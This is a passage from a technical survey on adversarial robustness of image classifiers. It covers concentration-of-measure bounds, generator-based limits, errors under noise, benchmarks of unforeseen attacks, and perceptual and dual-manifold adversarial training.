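Their attack, which keeps each point on its own sphere, stopped at the first error it reached. On the inner sphere, these errors were on average 0.18 from the starting point, while the two closest points among 10,000 random draws from that sphere were 1.25 apart. With the same kind of network and training, the attack found no errors in 10 to 90 dimensions, and in 100 dimensions the errors were on average about 0.7 from the starting point.

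A simpler network shows how a classifier can be so accurate and still have errors everywhere. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a network with one hidden layer that squares its inputs. Its decision boundary is the set of points where

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500}\alpha_i z_i^2 = 1$$

Here $z$ is the input after a rotation, and the coefficients $\alpha_i$ depend on the learned weights. The network classifies every point of both spheres correctly exactly when all 500 coefficients lie between $1/1.3^2 \approx 0.59$ and 1. After training on 50 million points, all 500 were in this range, and the network had no adversarial examples. After training on one million points, at least 325 were outside it. This second network also made no errors on 20 million random points, and Gilmer and colleagues estimated its error rate at about $10^{-20}$.

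The wrong coefficients don't cause errors on random points because they average out. A random point on the inner sphere has its length spread over all the coordinates, so each $z_i^2$ is close to 1/500 and the sum is close to the average coefficient. If that average is well inside the correct range, the point is classified correctly. But an attacker can pick a coefficient above 1 and move the point along the sphere towards the corresponding axis until the sum passes 1.

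Training alone does not remove such errors and can create them. When Gilmer and colleagues started the network with 500 correct coefficients and continued training, the average loss fell but the worst-case loss rose, and errors appeared within 1,000 steps.

### Why a rare error set is close to almost every point

Gilmer and colleagues prove a limit on the average distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest error. The limit depends only on the error rate and the number of dimensions, and it holds for every possible model. An informal version of the argument has three steps:

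1. Suppose that the errors cover a share $\mu$ of the sphere. By a theorem known as the isoperimetric inequality, the arrangement that keeps them farthest from the other points on average is a cap, the part of the sphere beyond a flat cut. A limit that holds for caps therefore holds for every error set.
2. The squares of a point's $n$ coordinates add up to 1, so each coordinate is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in size. In 500 dimensions this is 0.045. Nearly all of the sphere's area therefore lies close to the equator, whichever direction we choose as north.
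3. A single coordinate of a random point roughly follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{n}$. A cap with share $\mu$ therefore begins $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$ standard deviations above the equator, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

Since a typical point starts near the equator, its distance to the cap is about the height at which the cap begins:

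$$d \lesssim \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

For an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions, this gives 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. For one in a million, it gives 4.75/22.4, or about 0.21. Even at $10^{-20}$ the limit is only 0.41, on a sphere whose opposite poles are 2 apart. On an ordinary globe, by contrast, a cap with 1% of the area begins at a latitude of about 78 degrees, and a point on the equator is 1.27 radii away from it. Mathematicians call the high-dimensional effect concentration of measure, meaning that almost all of the probability lies within a short distance of any set that is not extremely small.

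This limit would matter little if the errors of real networks were far closer than it requires. Gilmer and colleagues checked this on 60 ordinarily trained networks, combining three architectures, five training-set sizes and four random initialisations. They estimated each network's error rate from a million random points and its average distance to an error from 100 attacks along the sphere. All the distances were close to the limit, even for the largest network, which had 29 million parameters and a quite different design from the network that squares its inputs.

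On this dataset, errors can lie much farther from ordinary inputs only if the model makes far fewer of them. Doubling the average distance from 0.10 to 0.21 requires cutting the error rate from 1% to about one in a million. The limit doesn't apply to a model with no errors, and the squaring network made none when trained on enough data.

### Data from a smooth generator

Photographs don't lie on spheres. Fawzi and colleagues instead assume that a generator $g$ turns normally distributed codes into images, and that it is smooth. In the simplest case this means that for some constant $L$, the Lipschitz constant, the distance between two images is at most $L$ times the distance between their codes. Their Theorem 1 then applies to every classifier for which no class holds more than half of the images:

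$$P\left(r_{\mathrm{in}}(x)\le\eta\right)\;\ge\;1-\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\;e^{-(\eta/L)^2/2}$$

The left side is the share of images that lie within a distance $\eta$ of another image in the generator's range that the classifier puts in a different class. When $\eta = 2L$, the exponential is $e^{-2} = 0.135$ and the square root is 1.253, so their product is 0.17. At least 83% of images are therefore within $2L$ of such an image.

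The proof uses the isoperimetric inequality for the normal distribution. If a set of codes has probability $\Phi(a)$, then the codes within distance $t$ of it have probability at least $\Phi(a+t)$. Suppose a class holds exactly half of the images. The codes of all other images then have probability 0.5, which is $\Phi(0)$, so the codes within distance 2 of them have probability at least $\Phi(2) = 97.7\%$. The remaining codes, at most 2.3% of the total, make up less than 5% of the class. More than 95% of the class therefore lies within distance 2 of a code from a different class, and moving that distance changes the generated image by at most $2L$. The figure of 83% is lower because it comes from a simplified formula.

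Whether $2L$ is small depends on the generator. A code with 100 entries has a typical length of about 10. If the generator produces images of the same typical length and $L$ is 1, a change of 2 is a fifth of that length. With more code entries and the same $L$, the relative change shrinks. If $L$ is close to the typical length of an image, the theorem is not useful.

Theorem 1 is about changed decisions, while the limit on the spheres is about errors. A smooth generator of digits can gradually turn a "5" into a "6", so even a perfect classifier has a decision boundary between them, and the theorem implies that this boundary is close to most digits. Fawzi and colleagues accept that either small changes can fool people too, or natural images do not come from a smooth generator with a high-dimensional latent space. If people are robust, the theorem mainly restricts which generators can model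 photographs.

They also use the inequality to explain why an attack on one classifier often works on another. If two classifiers disagree on at most a share $\delta$ of the images and no class is too large, then for at least $83\% - 2\delta$ of the images, a single change of size $2L$ alters both classifiers' decisions. When $\delta$ is 5%, this is at least 73% of the images. An attacker with access to only one classifier may fail to find the shared change.

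### How in-distribution and unconstrained robustness are related

An unconstrained attack can never need a larger change than an in-distribution attack, and it may need a far smaller one. Theorem 2 of Fawzi and colleagues shows that modifying the classifier can remove most of this difference. Given any classifier $f$, define a new one that first replaces its input with the nearest image in the generator's range and then applies $f$. On images from the generator the two classifiers agree, so they have the same accuracy and the same in-distribution robustness. For the new classifier, however,

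$$r_{\mathrm{unc}}(x)\ge\tfrac{1}{2}\,r_{\mathrm{in}}(x)$$

To prove this, let $x$ be an image from the generator and $x'$ any input on which the new classifier's decision differs from its decision on $x$. Let $\hat{x}$ be the generated image nearest to $x'$. Since $x$ is also a generated image, $\hat{x}$ is at least as close to $x'$ as $x$ is. The path from $x$ through $x'$ to $\hat{x}$ is therefore at most twice as long as the distance from $x$ to $x'$. But $\hat{x}$ is a generated image with a different decision from $x$, so its distance from $x$ is at least $r_{\mathrm{in}}(x)$.

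In the earlier example of the circle of radius 1, the classifier changes its answer when the first coordinate drops to 0.8. From the point $(1, 0)$, the unconstrained distance was 0.2 and the in-distribution distance about 0.63. If the classifier first moves every input to the nearest point of the circle, its boundary becomes the ray from the origin through $(0.8, 0.6)$, and the unconstrained distance rises to 0.6. This is well above the guaranteed minimum of half the in-distribution distance, about 0.32.

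A classifier's vulnerability to inputs off the data manifold can in principle be removed without reducing its accuracy, leaving only its vulnerability to inputs within the distribution. In practice, this requires a generator that matches the data and a reliable way to find the image in the generator's range nearest to a given input.

Fawzi and colleagues measured the distances for networks trained on CIFAR-10, using a generator whose codes have 100 entries. The table gives the distance within which a quarter of the images change class. Distances are percentages of the typical length of an image, except in the last column, where they are percentages of the typical length of a code.

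| Classifier | Training | Test error | Unconstrained | In-distribution | Change to the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical limit for any classifier | – | – | 10% | 10% | 1.6% |
| VGG | ordinary | 5.5% | 0.023% | 0.48% | 0.25% |
| Wide ResNet | ordinary | 3.9% | 0.020% | 0.59% | 0.30% |
| Wide ResNet | adversarial | 16.0% | 0.20% | 0.83% | 0.36% |

Adversarial training increased the unconstrained distance tenfold but the in-distribution distance only 1.4 times. Even for the robust model, the in-distribution distance is 12 times smaller than the limit. Fawzi and colleagues suspect that the limit for images is too high because their estimate of the generator's smoothness is cautious. The limit for codes does not depend on that estimate, and the robust model's distance is still more than four times smaller than that limit.

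### Errors under random noise

The same geometry applies around a single photograph, as Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, showed by comparing adversarial changes with random ones. They add normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value of an image $x_0$ and measure the share $\mu$ of noisy copies that the model gets wrong. If the model's decision boundary near $x_0$ is flat, this share determines the distance to the nearest error:

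$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

With noise of $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 away. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a typical noisy copy is $0.1\sqrt{3072} = 5.54$ away, about 24 times as far. Noise is spread over all directions and moves the image only slightly towards the boundary, while an attacker can make the whole change in that direction.

Real networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested how well the formula predicts the distance to a network's nearest error. For each test image, they found the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies fail, then used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. They used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks with ordinary training and with training on noisy images, plus an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Most images lay close to the predicted line. The adversarially trained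 network departed from it the most, with errors farther away than the formula predicted from its performance in noise.

Individual images can deviate a great deal from the formula's predictions. For one ImageNet picture of a panda, the model labeled 0.1% of noisy copies "miniature poodle", and the formula predicted that the nearest such error would be at distance 0.246. An attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189, but an attack that accepted any wrong label found an image labeled "indri" at 0.024. If the boundary at that distance were flat, the model would label 38% of the noisy copies "indri".

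They also proved a version that doesn't assume a flat boundary. It measures distance from a noisy copy of an image instead of the clean image. By the isoperimetric inequality, the median distance to the nearest error is at most $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ for any model, and a flat boundary reaches this limit. All five networks were already close to it. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training moved errors farther away mainly by reducing the error rate in noise. The robust MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues was an exception because it resisted small changes better without making fewer errors in noise.

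A noisy photograph is usually not a sample from the data distribution, so these results don't directly concern in-distribution adversarial examples. But the formula also applies to a search over latent codes or scene parameters if the boundary there is roughly flat, and it suggests when such a search is worth the effort. At an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is closer than a typical random change by a factor of $\sqrt{n}/2.33$. This factor is 4.3 for a code with 100 entries, but only 1.4 for the ten camera parameters of Madan and colleagues. With so few parameters, random sampling should find errors almost as close as those found by CMA-Search, so the lack of a random-sampling baseline is more serious.

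Ford and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy on corrupted images alongside robust accuracy. Several defences that had appeared to work only because they made gradients useless to the attacker also failed to improve accuracy on noisy images. However, robustness to noise does not guarantee robustness to other corruptions. Training on noise and adversarial training both made CIFAR-10 networks less accurate on images with fog or reduced contrast. At the most severe loss of contrast, the adversarially trained network classified 55.3% of images correctly, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary network.

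### How much of the vulnerability geometry forces

The theorem for the spheres depends on the data varying equally in all directions, which images don't do. To show the difference on MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues found the direction in pixel space along which the digits vary most, and marked as errors the 1% of training images farthest along it. This region also held 1% of the test images, and the average distance from a test image to it was 6.59. An ordinary convolutional network that they trained had a lower error rate, 0.7%, but the average distance to its nearest error was only 1.3.

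The average distance to the region beyond a cut depends strongly on the cut's direction. A similar cut across a direction in which the digits hardly vary produced a region that held only 0.01% of the images, yet the average distance to it was 0.084. On the sphere, the data have the same spread in every direction, so even a rare error set has to be close. On MNIST, a classifier could confine its errors to the far end of a direction in which the digits vary widely, and most digits would be far from them.

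No learning method produced the hand-made set, and it may be impossible to train a classifier with exactly those errors. But geometry alone evidently doesn't force errors to be as close as the ordinary network's distance of 1.3. The robust MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues has an error rate of 1.4%, and its nearest errors are about 5.0 away on average, although Gilmer and colleagues expect the true distance to be somewhat smaller because attacks can miss the nearest error. The nearest point of the hand-made set may not be a digit, and the nearest error within the data distribution can only be farther away, so geometry does even less to force such errors close to ordinary inputs.

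Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, turned this kind of construction into a general method. For a distribution $p$ they define

$$h(\alpha,\varepsilon) = \inf\left\{\,p(E_\varepsilon)\;:\;p(E)\ge\alpha\,\right\}$$

where $E_\varepsilon$ contains every point within $\varepsilon$ of the set $E$. Any classifier with an error rate of $\alpha$ has an error within $\varepsilon$ of at least a share $h$ of the images. The best robust accuracy left after subtracting $h$ from 1 is the intrinsic robustness of the distribution.

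To estimate $h$ from a dataset, they search among simply shaped sets for one that contains a share $\alpha$ of the images and has as few others as possible nearby. When the limit is on how much each pixel can change, each set is everything outside a collection of boxes. They prove that the estimate converges to the true value if the number of boxes and the number of images grow together at suitable rates. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, robust models fell far short of the estimated limit in most settings. They conclude that concentration of measure is not the only cause of the vulnerability.

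The function $h$ ignores labels, so the best error set could be a region that no sensible classifier would misclassify. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that understanding the limits on robustness requires data labels.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, approached the limits through generators. They used a separate generator for each class, as Stutz and colleagues did for their attack, so the theory no longer needs a smooth path from one class to another. If a classifier has an error rate of $\alpha$ in every class, its robust accuracy under changes of Euclidean length $\varepsilon$ is at most about

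$$1-\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)+\varepsilon/L\right)$$

where $L$ is the largest Lipschitz constant among the generators, which they estimate by sampling codes near one another. For ten ImageNet classes produced by the generator BigGAN, the constants for the individual classes were roughly 10 to 15. With $\alpha = 15\%$, $\varepsilon = 2$ and $L = 15$, the expression is $1-\Phi(-1.04+0.13)$, or about 82%.

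They then trained robust models on 50,000 generated images, so that the models and the theory referred to the same distribution:

| Generated data | Change allowed | Best robust accuracy | Estimated limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 94.8% | 98.2% |
| MNIST | 2 | 83.5% | 97.8% |
| MNIST | 3 | 58.9% | 97.2% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 1 | 68.5% | 83.5% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 2 | 49.1% | 81.8% |
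| Ten ImageNet classes | 3 | 27.8% | 80.0% |

The MNIST models had 60,000 training images. Sampling tends to miss the directions in which a generator stretches distances most, so the estimated constants are probably too low. The true limits are therefore probably even higher, which would widen the gap.

Zhang and colleagues also attacked the robust models within the distribution, by searching for a code whose image fools the model while staying as close as possible to the starting image. For the same maximum pixel change, robust accuracy was much higher than under ordinary pixel attacks and closer to the theoretical limit, especially on the ImageNet classes. Part of the higher accuracy may be due to a weak attack, because the search is hard to start well and sensitive to its settings.

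This result fits with the success of latent attacks on robust models, since the two kinds of experiment measure closeness differently. A small step in the latent code can change many pixels by a large amount, which produces an image within the limit on code changes but outside the limit on pixel changes. Errors within the distribution can therefore be common among images close to a given image in content, but rare among those close to it in pixels.

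### Larger images

The geometric theorems predict that attacks become easier as images gain pixels. Testing this on existing benchmarks is difficult because large and small images usually show different things. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) therefore shrank the same high-resolution pictures to four sizes, from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. They used three datasets: vegetable seeds, food, and AI-generated images to sort by the generator that made them. They trained 192 networks, one for each combination of dataset, image size, architecture (four) and training or defence method (four, including ordinary and adversarial training).

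Each network's robustness was measured as the mean squared change per pixel value needed to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. Among the most robust networks at each image size, this change shrank as the images got larger, by a factor of about 6 on food images and more than 20 on AI-generated ones. Adversarial training produced the most robust network in every case but one, so the trend holds for robust models as well as ordinary ones.

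The interpretation of this result depends on how the change is measured. A 400-by-400 image has 39 times as many values as a 64-by-64 image, so if the total Euclidean length of the required change had stayed the same, the mean squared change would have fallen 39-fold. It fell less than that, so the total length increased, by a factor of about 2.6 on food and 1.3 on the AI-generated images. Attacks still became easier relative to the size of the image, because the image's own length grows by a larger factor.

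Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also tested whether the theorems apply to such images. One theorem covers images spread over the whole cube of possible pixel values, and it is informative only if no class is concentrated in a tiny part of the cube. They enclosed each class in a box aligned with its main directions of variation and expressed the box's volume as $e^{-\lambda n}$, where $n$ is the number of pixel values. For the seeds, the average $\lambda$ rose from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96. For changes of the size used in their attacks, the theorem is informative only if $\lambda$ is below about 0.0003. At the measured values, its lower limit on the share of vulnerable images is negative, so it doesn't show that any of them are vulnerable.

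The boxes are probably too small. So that there would be more images than dimensions, 300 photographs of each kind of seed were turned into at least 30,000 images by flipping, rotating, cropping and filtering, and these vary less than 30,000 separate photographs would. But the measured values are thousands of times the threshold, so larger boxes are unlikely to make the theorem apply.

Small class volumes allow robust classification in principle but don't ensure it, because the classes must also be far enough apart. Nobody has been able to check that separation for natural images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore leave open whether larger images are easier to attack because of the data's geometry or because of how neural networks are built. Salvatore and colleagues favour an explanation based on the networks, specifically the dimension of the region that a network assigns to each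 class.

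## Why robustness to small pixel changes does not carry over

Suppose a picture is 224 pixels high and wide, with a black left half and a white right half. Moving the border one pixel to the right turns a column of 224 pixels from white to black. On a scale from 0 to 1, this changes 672 colour values by 1.0 each, about 32 times the usual bound of 8/255, though the picture looks the same to a person. The Euclidean length of the change is $\sqrt{672}$, or about 26. An attacker who changed all 150,528 values in the image by the full bound would produce a change of length only about 12.

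Adversarial training within the bound never includes such a change, because the column stays within 8/255 of white in every attacked copy of the picture. The model may still handle the shifted border, since its training set contains borders in many positions, but the training does not specifically target the position it handles worst.

A larger bound doesn't solve the problem. At a bound of 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, and no classifier could then do better than guessing. The bound therefore has to stay well below 0.5, while the border requires a bound of 1.0.

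Other changes that people barely notice also differ widely in how much they alter the pixels. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) attacked photographs within an $L_\infty$ bound, within an $L_2$ bound, through the coefficients of a JPEG file, by slight warping and by recolouring. The pixel distances varied so much between these five attacks that a model trained to resist all changes within a norm bound wide enough to cover them would perform poorly.

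### ImageNet-UA: attacks left out of training

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, measured how much protection against one attack carries over to others. They adversarially trained 48 networks on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Their benchmark, ImageNet-UA, tests a network on six attacks that should not be used in training: warping, JPEG changes, fog, snow, striped "Gabor" noise, and an $L_1$ attack, which limits the sum of the pixel changes.

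Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so they divide a network's accuracy by what specialised training can achieve. For an attack $A$ at six strengths $\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_6$,

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100\times\frac{\sum_{k}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

where Acc is the network's accuracy under the attack and ATA is the best accuracy they obtained by training against that same attack. A score of 100 matches the specialists. The mean over the six attacks is the mUAR.

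| Training | Bound (pixel scale 0–255) | Accuracy on untouched images | Score against $L_\infty$ attack | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | – | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| $L_\infty$ | 2 | 85.5% | 59.8 | 36.9 |
| $L_\infty$ | 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| $L_\infty$ | 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| $L_\infty$ | 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| $L_\infty$ | 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| $L_2$ | 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
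| $L_2$ | 4,800 | 68.3% | 80.4 | 50.5 |

Up to a bound of 4, the $L_\infty$ score and the mUAR rise together. Between 8 and 16, the $L_\infty$ score rises while the mUAR falls, so a leaderboard based on $L_\infty$ attacks would rank a network higher even though it is worse against other attacks. Lower accuracy on unmodified images doesn't explain the drop in mUAR, because the last $L_2$ network is even less accurate on them and keeps its mUAR. The usual bound of 8 is at the edge of the decline, so training with it does help against other attacks, though the mUAR remains far below 100.

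The paper's later version, by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019, revised 2023), replaced the six attacks with nineteen. Each is a differentiable function $A(x,\delta)$ that turns an image $x$ and some adjustable numbers $\delta$ into a new image, and the attacker runs projected gradient descent on $\delta$ within a limit. The benchmark uses eight of them. Wood, Kaleidoscope, Gabor and Snow overlay the image with rings, coloured polygons, striped noise and snowflakes respectively. Glitch slides the colour channels of horizontal bands apart, Pixel coarsens the image block by block, Elastic warps it and JPEG alters its compressed form. The new score, UA2, is the mean accuracy under the eight attacks at medium strength.

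The table shows some of the ImageNet results in per cent. The last two columns split UA2 into JPEG and the average of the other seven attacks.

| Network | Training | Untouched | Pixel attack (4/255) | UA2 | JPEG | Other seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ordinary | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| ResNet-50 | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 | 6.9 | 10.4 |
| ResNet-50 | $L_2$, 5 | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 | 39.7 | 10.2 |
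| ViT-base | $L_\infty$, 4/255 | 76.8 | 57.1 | 25.8 | 52.6 | 22.0 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | ordinary | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 | 0.0 | 21.9 |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | ordinary | 86.1 | 15.3 | 27.7 | 14.3 | 29.6 |

For a fixed architecture, pixel training helps against the other attacks, but the ResNet-50 that withstands 39% of pixel attacks withstands only about 10% of the others. Kaufmann and colleagues recommend $L_2$ training as the stronger baseline, but in these results its whole advantage over $L_\infty$ training comes from the JPEG attack, which resembles a pixel attack more than the others do.

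Pixel robustness also isn't necessary for a good score. ConvNeXt-V2-large fails on every image under the pixel attack but equals the robust ViT on the seven attacks other than JPEG. It is a larger network trained on more data, so the comparison doesn't show that adversarial training on pixel changes is useless. Without any adversarial training, the newer ConvNeXt design with self-supervised pretraining scored up to 19.1, while its predecessor of the same size scored 10.6.

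The top score is doubtful. It came from DINOv2, a network pretrained without labels on a very large image collection. When Kaufmann and colleagues repeated the pixel attack on DINOv2 with stronger methods from AutoAttack, its accuracy fell from 15.3% to 0%, while a robust ResNet-50 lost only about five points. The eight attacks use the same plain gradient descent as the first pixel attack, so DINOv2's UA2 may be inflated too.

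Random versions of the attacks give nearly the opposite ranking. With unoptimised overlays and distortions, the ordinary ResNet-50 keeps 55.2% accuracy and the $L_\infty$-trained one 40.6%. Optimising the attacks lowers these figures to 1.6% and 10.0%. Pixel training therefore lowers a network's accuracy on average distortions but raises it on the worst ones, much as Ford and colleagues found with fog and contrast. In one comparison, 1,000 random tries per image left accuracy at 74.1%, while gradient search reduced it to 7.2%.

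Most of these attacks leave the data distribution, since changes such as pasted polygons are rare in ImageNet photographs. The attacks show that pixel robustness transfers poorly to other visible changes, which is necessary but not sufficient for the argument about in-distribution attacks. They mostly preserve the labels, as human raters named the right class for 91.2% of the attacked images, compared with 95.4% of clean ones. Glitch was the exception, at 80.2%.

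*Position* (2024), a position paper on defending against many attacks, points out that the benchmark runs only eight of its attacks, at three strengths, to limit computation. More fundamentally, it says that when a defence works against one attack, researchers know little about which others it will resist. Most work on unforeseen attacks concerns changes that people can't see.

### Why the changes that still fool robust models look meaningful

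When an attacker makes large changes to a picture to fool an ordinary network, the result looks like the original with noise on it. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) reported that the same procedure tends to draw recognisable features of another class when used against a robust network. The gradients of robust networks, displayed as images, also highlight the parts of a picture that matter to a person, and researchers call these perceptually aligned gradients. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) also found them under randomised smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by averaging its answers over noisy copies of the input, so the effect is not limited to training on attacked images.

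A model with two inputs shows how this could arise. Suppose the first input is −1 for one class and +1 for the other, while the second is always 0. The model classifies by the sign of $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Ordinary training leaves $w_2$ at its random starting value, because its gradient is proportional to $x_2$. If that value is large, a small change to $x_2$ flips the answer, even though $x_2$ carries no information about the class. Adversarial training shrinks $w_2$ towards zero, but it has to keep $w_1$ to tell the classes apart. An attacker then has to change $x_1$, and pushing $x_1$ from −1 towards +1 makes the input resemble the other class.

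Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, give the general version. Let $\nabla f$ be the gradient of the model's output at a point on the data manifold, and let $P^{\perp}$ keep only the part of a vector perpendicular to the manifold there. Small random noise $u$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ changes the output by about $\nabla f\cdot u$, whose mean square is $\sigma^2\|\nabla f\|^2$. The perpendicular part of the noise alone contributes $\sigma^2\|P^{\perp}\nabla f\|^2$. The share of the model's sensitivity that lies off the manifold is therefore

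$$\rho = \frac{\|P^{\perp}\nabla f\|^2}{\|\nabla f\|^2}$$

A small $\rho$ means that the model is much more robust off the manifold than on it, and that its gradient points almost along the manifold. A gradient in a random direction would have a $\rho$ of about 0.99 on CIFAR-10, assuming the earlier estimate of 20 dimensions out of 3,072. Srinivas and colleagues report that, in their experiments, several kinds of robust training made networks more robust off the manifold than on it, and that this property was associated with gradients that look meaningful.

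They also prove that the gradients of a perfect classifier lie along the part of the image that determines its class. In photographs of cats and dogs against unrelated backgrounds, that part is the animal. Class probabilities are undefined off the manifold, so the proof first spreads the data slightly with noise to define them there. It is only a hypothesis that people find a gradient meaningful exactly when it lies along this part of the image.

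Robust training reduces a network's leftover sensitivity to changes that move an input off the data manifold, so the remaining loss gradient comes mostly from what the network uses to separate the classes. Stutz and colleagues argued that the loss gradient of an accurate classifier is perpendicular to the manifold, but this does not contradict the point above, because their argument concerns ordinary networks, which keep that sensitivity.

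Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the link in the reverse direction by training classifiers directly to have aligned gradients. The classifiers became substantially more robust, and better alignment brought more robustness.

On this account, the errors left in a robust model lie disproportionately in directions along which natural images vary, which is where in-distribution attacks search. Robust training need not make those errors more common, since $\rho$ compares two sensitivities and both can fall. In the measurements by Fawzi and colleagues, adversarial training increased the unconstrained distance far more than the in-distribution distance, which is the pattern a falling $\rho$ would produce. The account holds for very small noise but explains little about a border that moves by a whole pixel, because that is a long step that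 leaves the flat patch around the original image.

Because these changes draw features of another class, they are also more likely than noise to change the true label.

### Training on pixel and latent attacks together

If pixel attacks cover the directions off the manifold and latent attacks the directions along it, training on both is an obvious remedy. Lin and colleagues call this dual manifold adversarial training. With $g(w_i)$ for the image that their generator produces from code $w_i$, it minimises the sum of two worst cases:

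$$\min_\theta \sum_i\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, g(w_i)+\delta, y_i) + \max_{\|\lambda\|_\infty\le\eta} L(\theta, g(w_i+\lambda), y_i)\right]$$

The earlier results on their ten ImageNet categories showed that this protects against both attacks used in training. They also tested their networks on seven attacks that none of the networks had trained on. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

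| Training | Fog | Snow | Elastic | Gabor | JPEG | $L_2$ | $L_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0.03 | 0.06 | 1.20 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 1.70 | 0.00 |
| pixel | 19.76 | 46.39 | 50.32 | 50.43 | 10.23 | 41.98 | 21.21 |
| latent | 22.39 | 28.38 | 48.74 | 5.19 | 0.49 | 5.92 | 14.67 |
| both | 31.78 | 51.19 | 56.09 | 51.61 | 14.31 | 51.36 | 29.68 |

Training on both pixel and latent attacks beats training on pixel attacks alone against all seven test attacks, by 12 points on fog and about one on Gabor noise. Latent training alone does almost nothing against Gabor noise or JPEG changes, but adding it to pixel training still helps against both. Compared with pixel training alone, the combined training lowers accuracy under the pixel attack by only about one point.

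Part of the gain could come from training on more attacked images, because dual training uses two per photograph and pixel training uses one. A network trained on two different pixel attacks would have been a useful control. Lin and colleagues also found a gain when they repeated the comparison with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises any difference between the model's outputs on an image and on its attacked copy. Adding latent attacks raised accuracy on fog from 18.14% to 30.64% and on JPEG changes from 14.06% to 23.62%, but lowered it by about one percentage point on snow and Gabor noise.

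Lin and colleagues trained their networks on generated images, so they also tested them on the original photographs. Over the six attacks other than $L_1$, accuracy averaged 35.1% with pixel training and 41.3% with dual training, nearly the same gap as on generated images. The $L_1$ results for the four adversarially trained networks match those on generated images to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error, so I would leave them out.

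### Bounding the perceptual distance

Laidlaw and colleagues change the bound itself. They measure the distance between two images with LPIPS, the similarity score based on a neural network's activations. With $\phi(x)$ for the normalised activations on image $x$, the attacker may use any image $\tilde x$ for which

$$\|\phi(\tilde x)-\phi(x)\|_2\le\varepsilon$$

Perceptual adversarial training is ordinary adversarial training with this limit in place of the pixel limit. To check that the distance tracks human judgement, Laidlaw and colleagues showed people pairs of images, one second each, and asked whether the two were the same. Across seven kinds of attack, the LPIPS distance computed with AlexNet, an early image classifier, had a correlation of 0.94 with how often people noticed the change. The pixel distance $L_2$ tracked their judgements less well than even a distance computed from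 an untrained network's activations.

The table gives accuracies in per cent on ImageNet-100. "All five" is the share of images the model classifies correctly under all five attacks, and the last column is accuracy under an attack within the LPIPS limit. An ordinarily trained network classified 89.1% of unmodified images correctly, but its accuracy fell to 2.4% under recolouring and 0.0% under every other attack.

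| Training | Untouched | $L_\infty$ | $L_2$ | JPEG | Warping | Recolouring | All five | Perceptual attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$ | 81.7 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| $L_2$ | 75.3 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 12.3 | 0.5 |
| perceptual | 72.6 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 53.0 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 32.5 | 2.4 |

The perceptual model was not trained on any of the five attacks, yet it withstands all five on 32.5% of images, compared with 12.3% for the best competitor. It does better than the $L_2$-trained model against warping and recolouring, but slightly worse against the other three attacks. Laidlaw and colleagues report that it raises average accuracy on unseen attacks from 31.5% to 46.4%. That overstates the gain, because their averages for the norm-trained models appear to count accuracy on the training attack as zero. On the four attacks other than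 $L_2$, the $L_2$ model averages 39.2% and the perceptual model 48.6%.

The five "unseen" attacks are also, in effect, mostly special cases of the perceptual attack used in training. They make changes that people hardly notice, so they mostly stay within the perceptual limit, and nearly every image vulnerable to an $L_2$ or warping attack is also vulnerable to the perceptual attack. When Kaufmann and colleagues tested perceptual training on their eight attacks, which are more visible, it scored 26.2 on ImageNet-100, against 25.0 for their best $L_2$ model. A variant with an added penalty on variation in the network's high-level features reached 29.5, with accuracy on unmodified images down from 75.0% to 69.4%.

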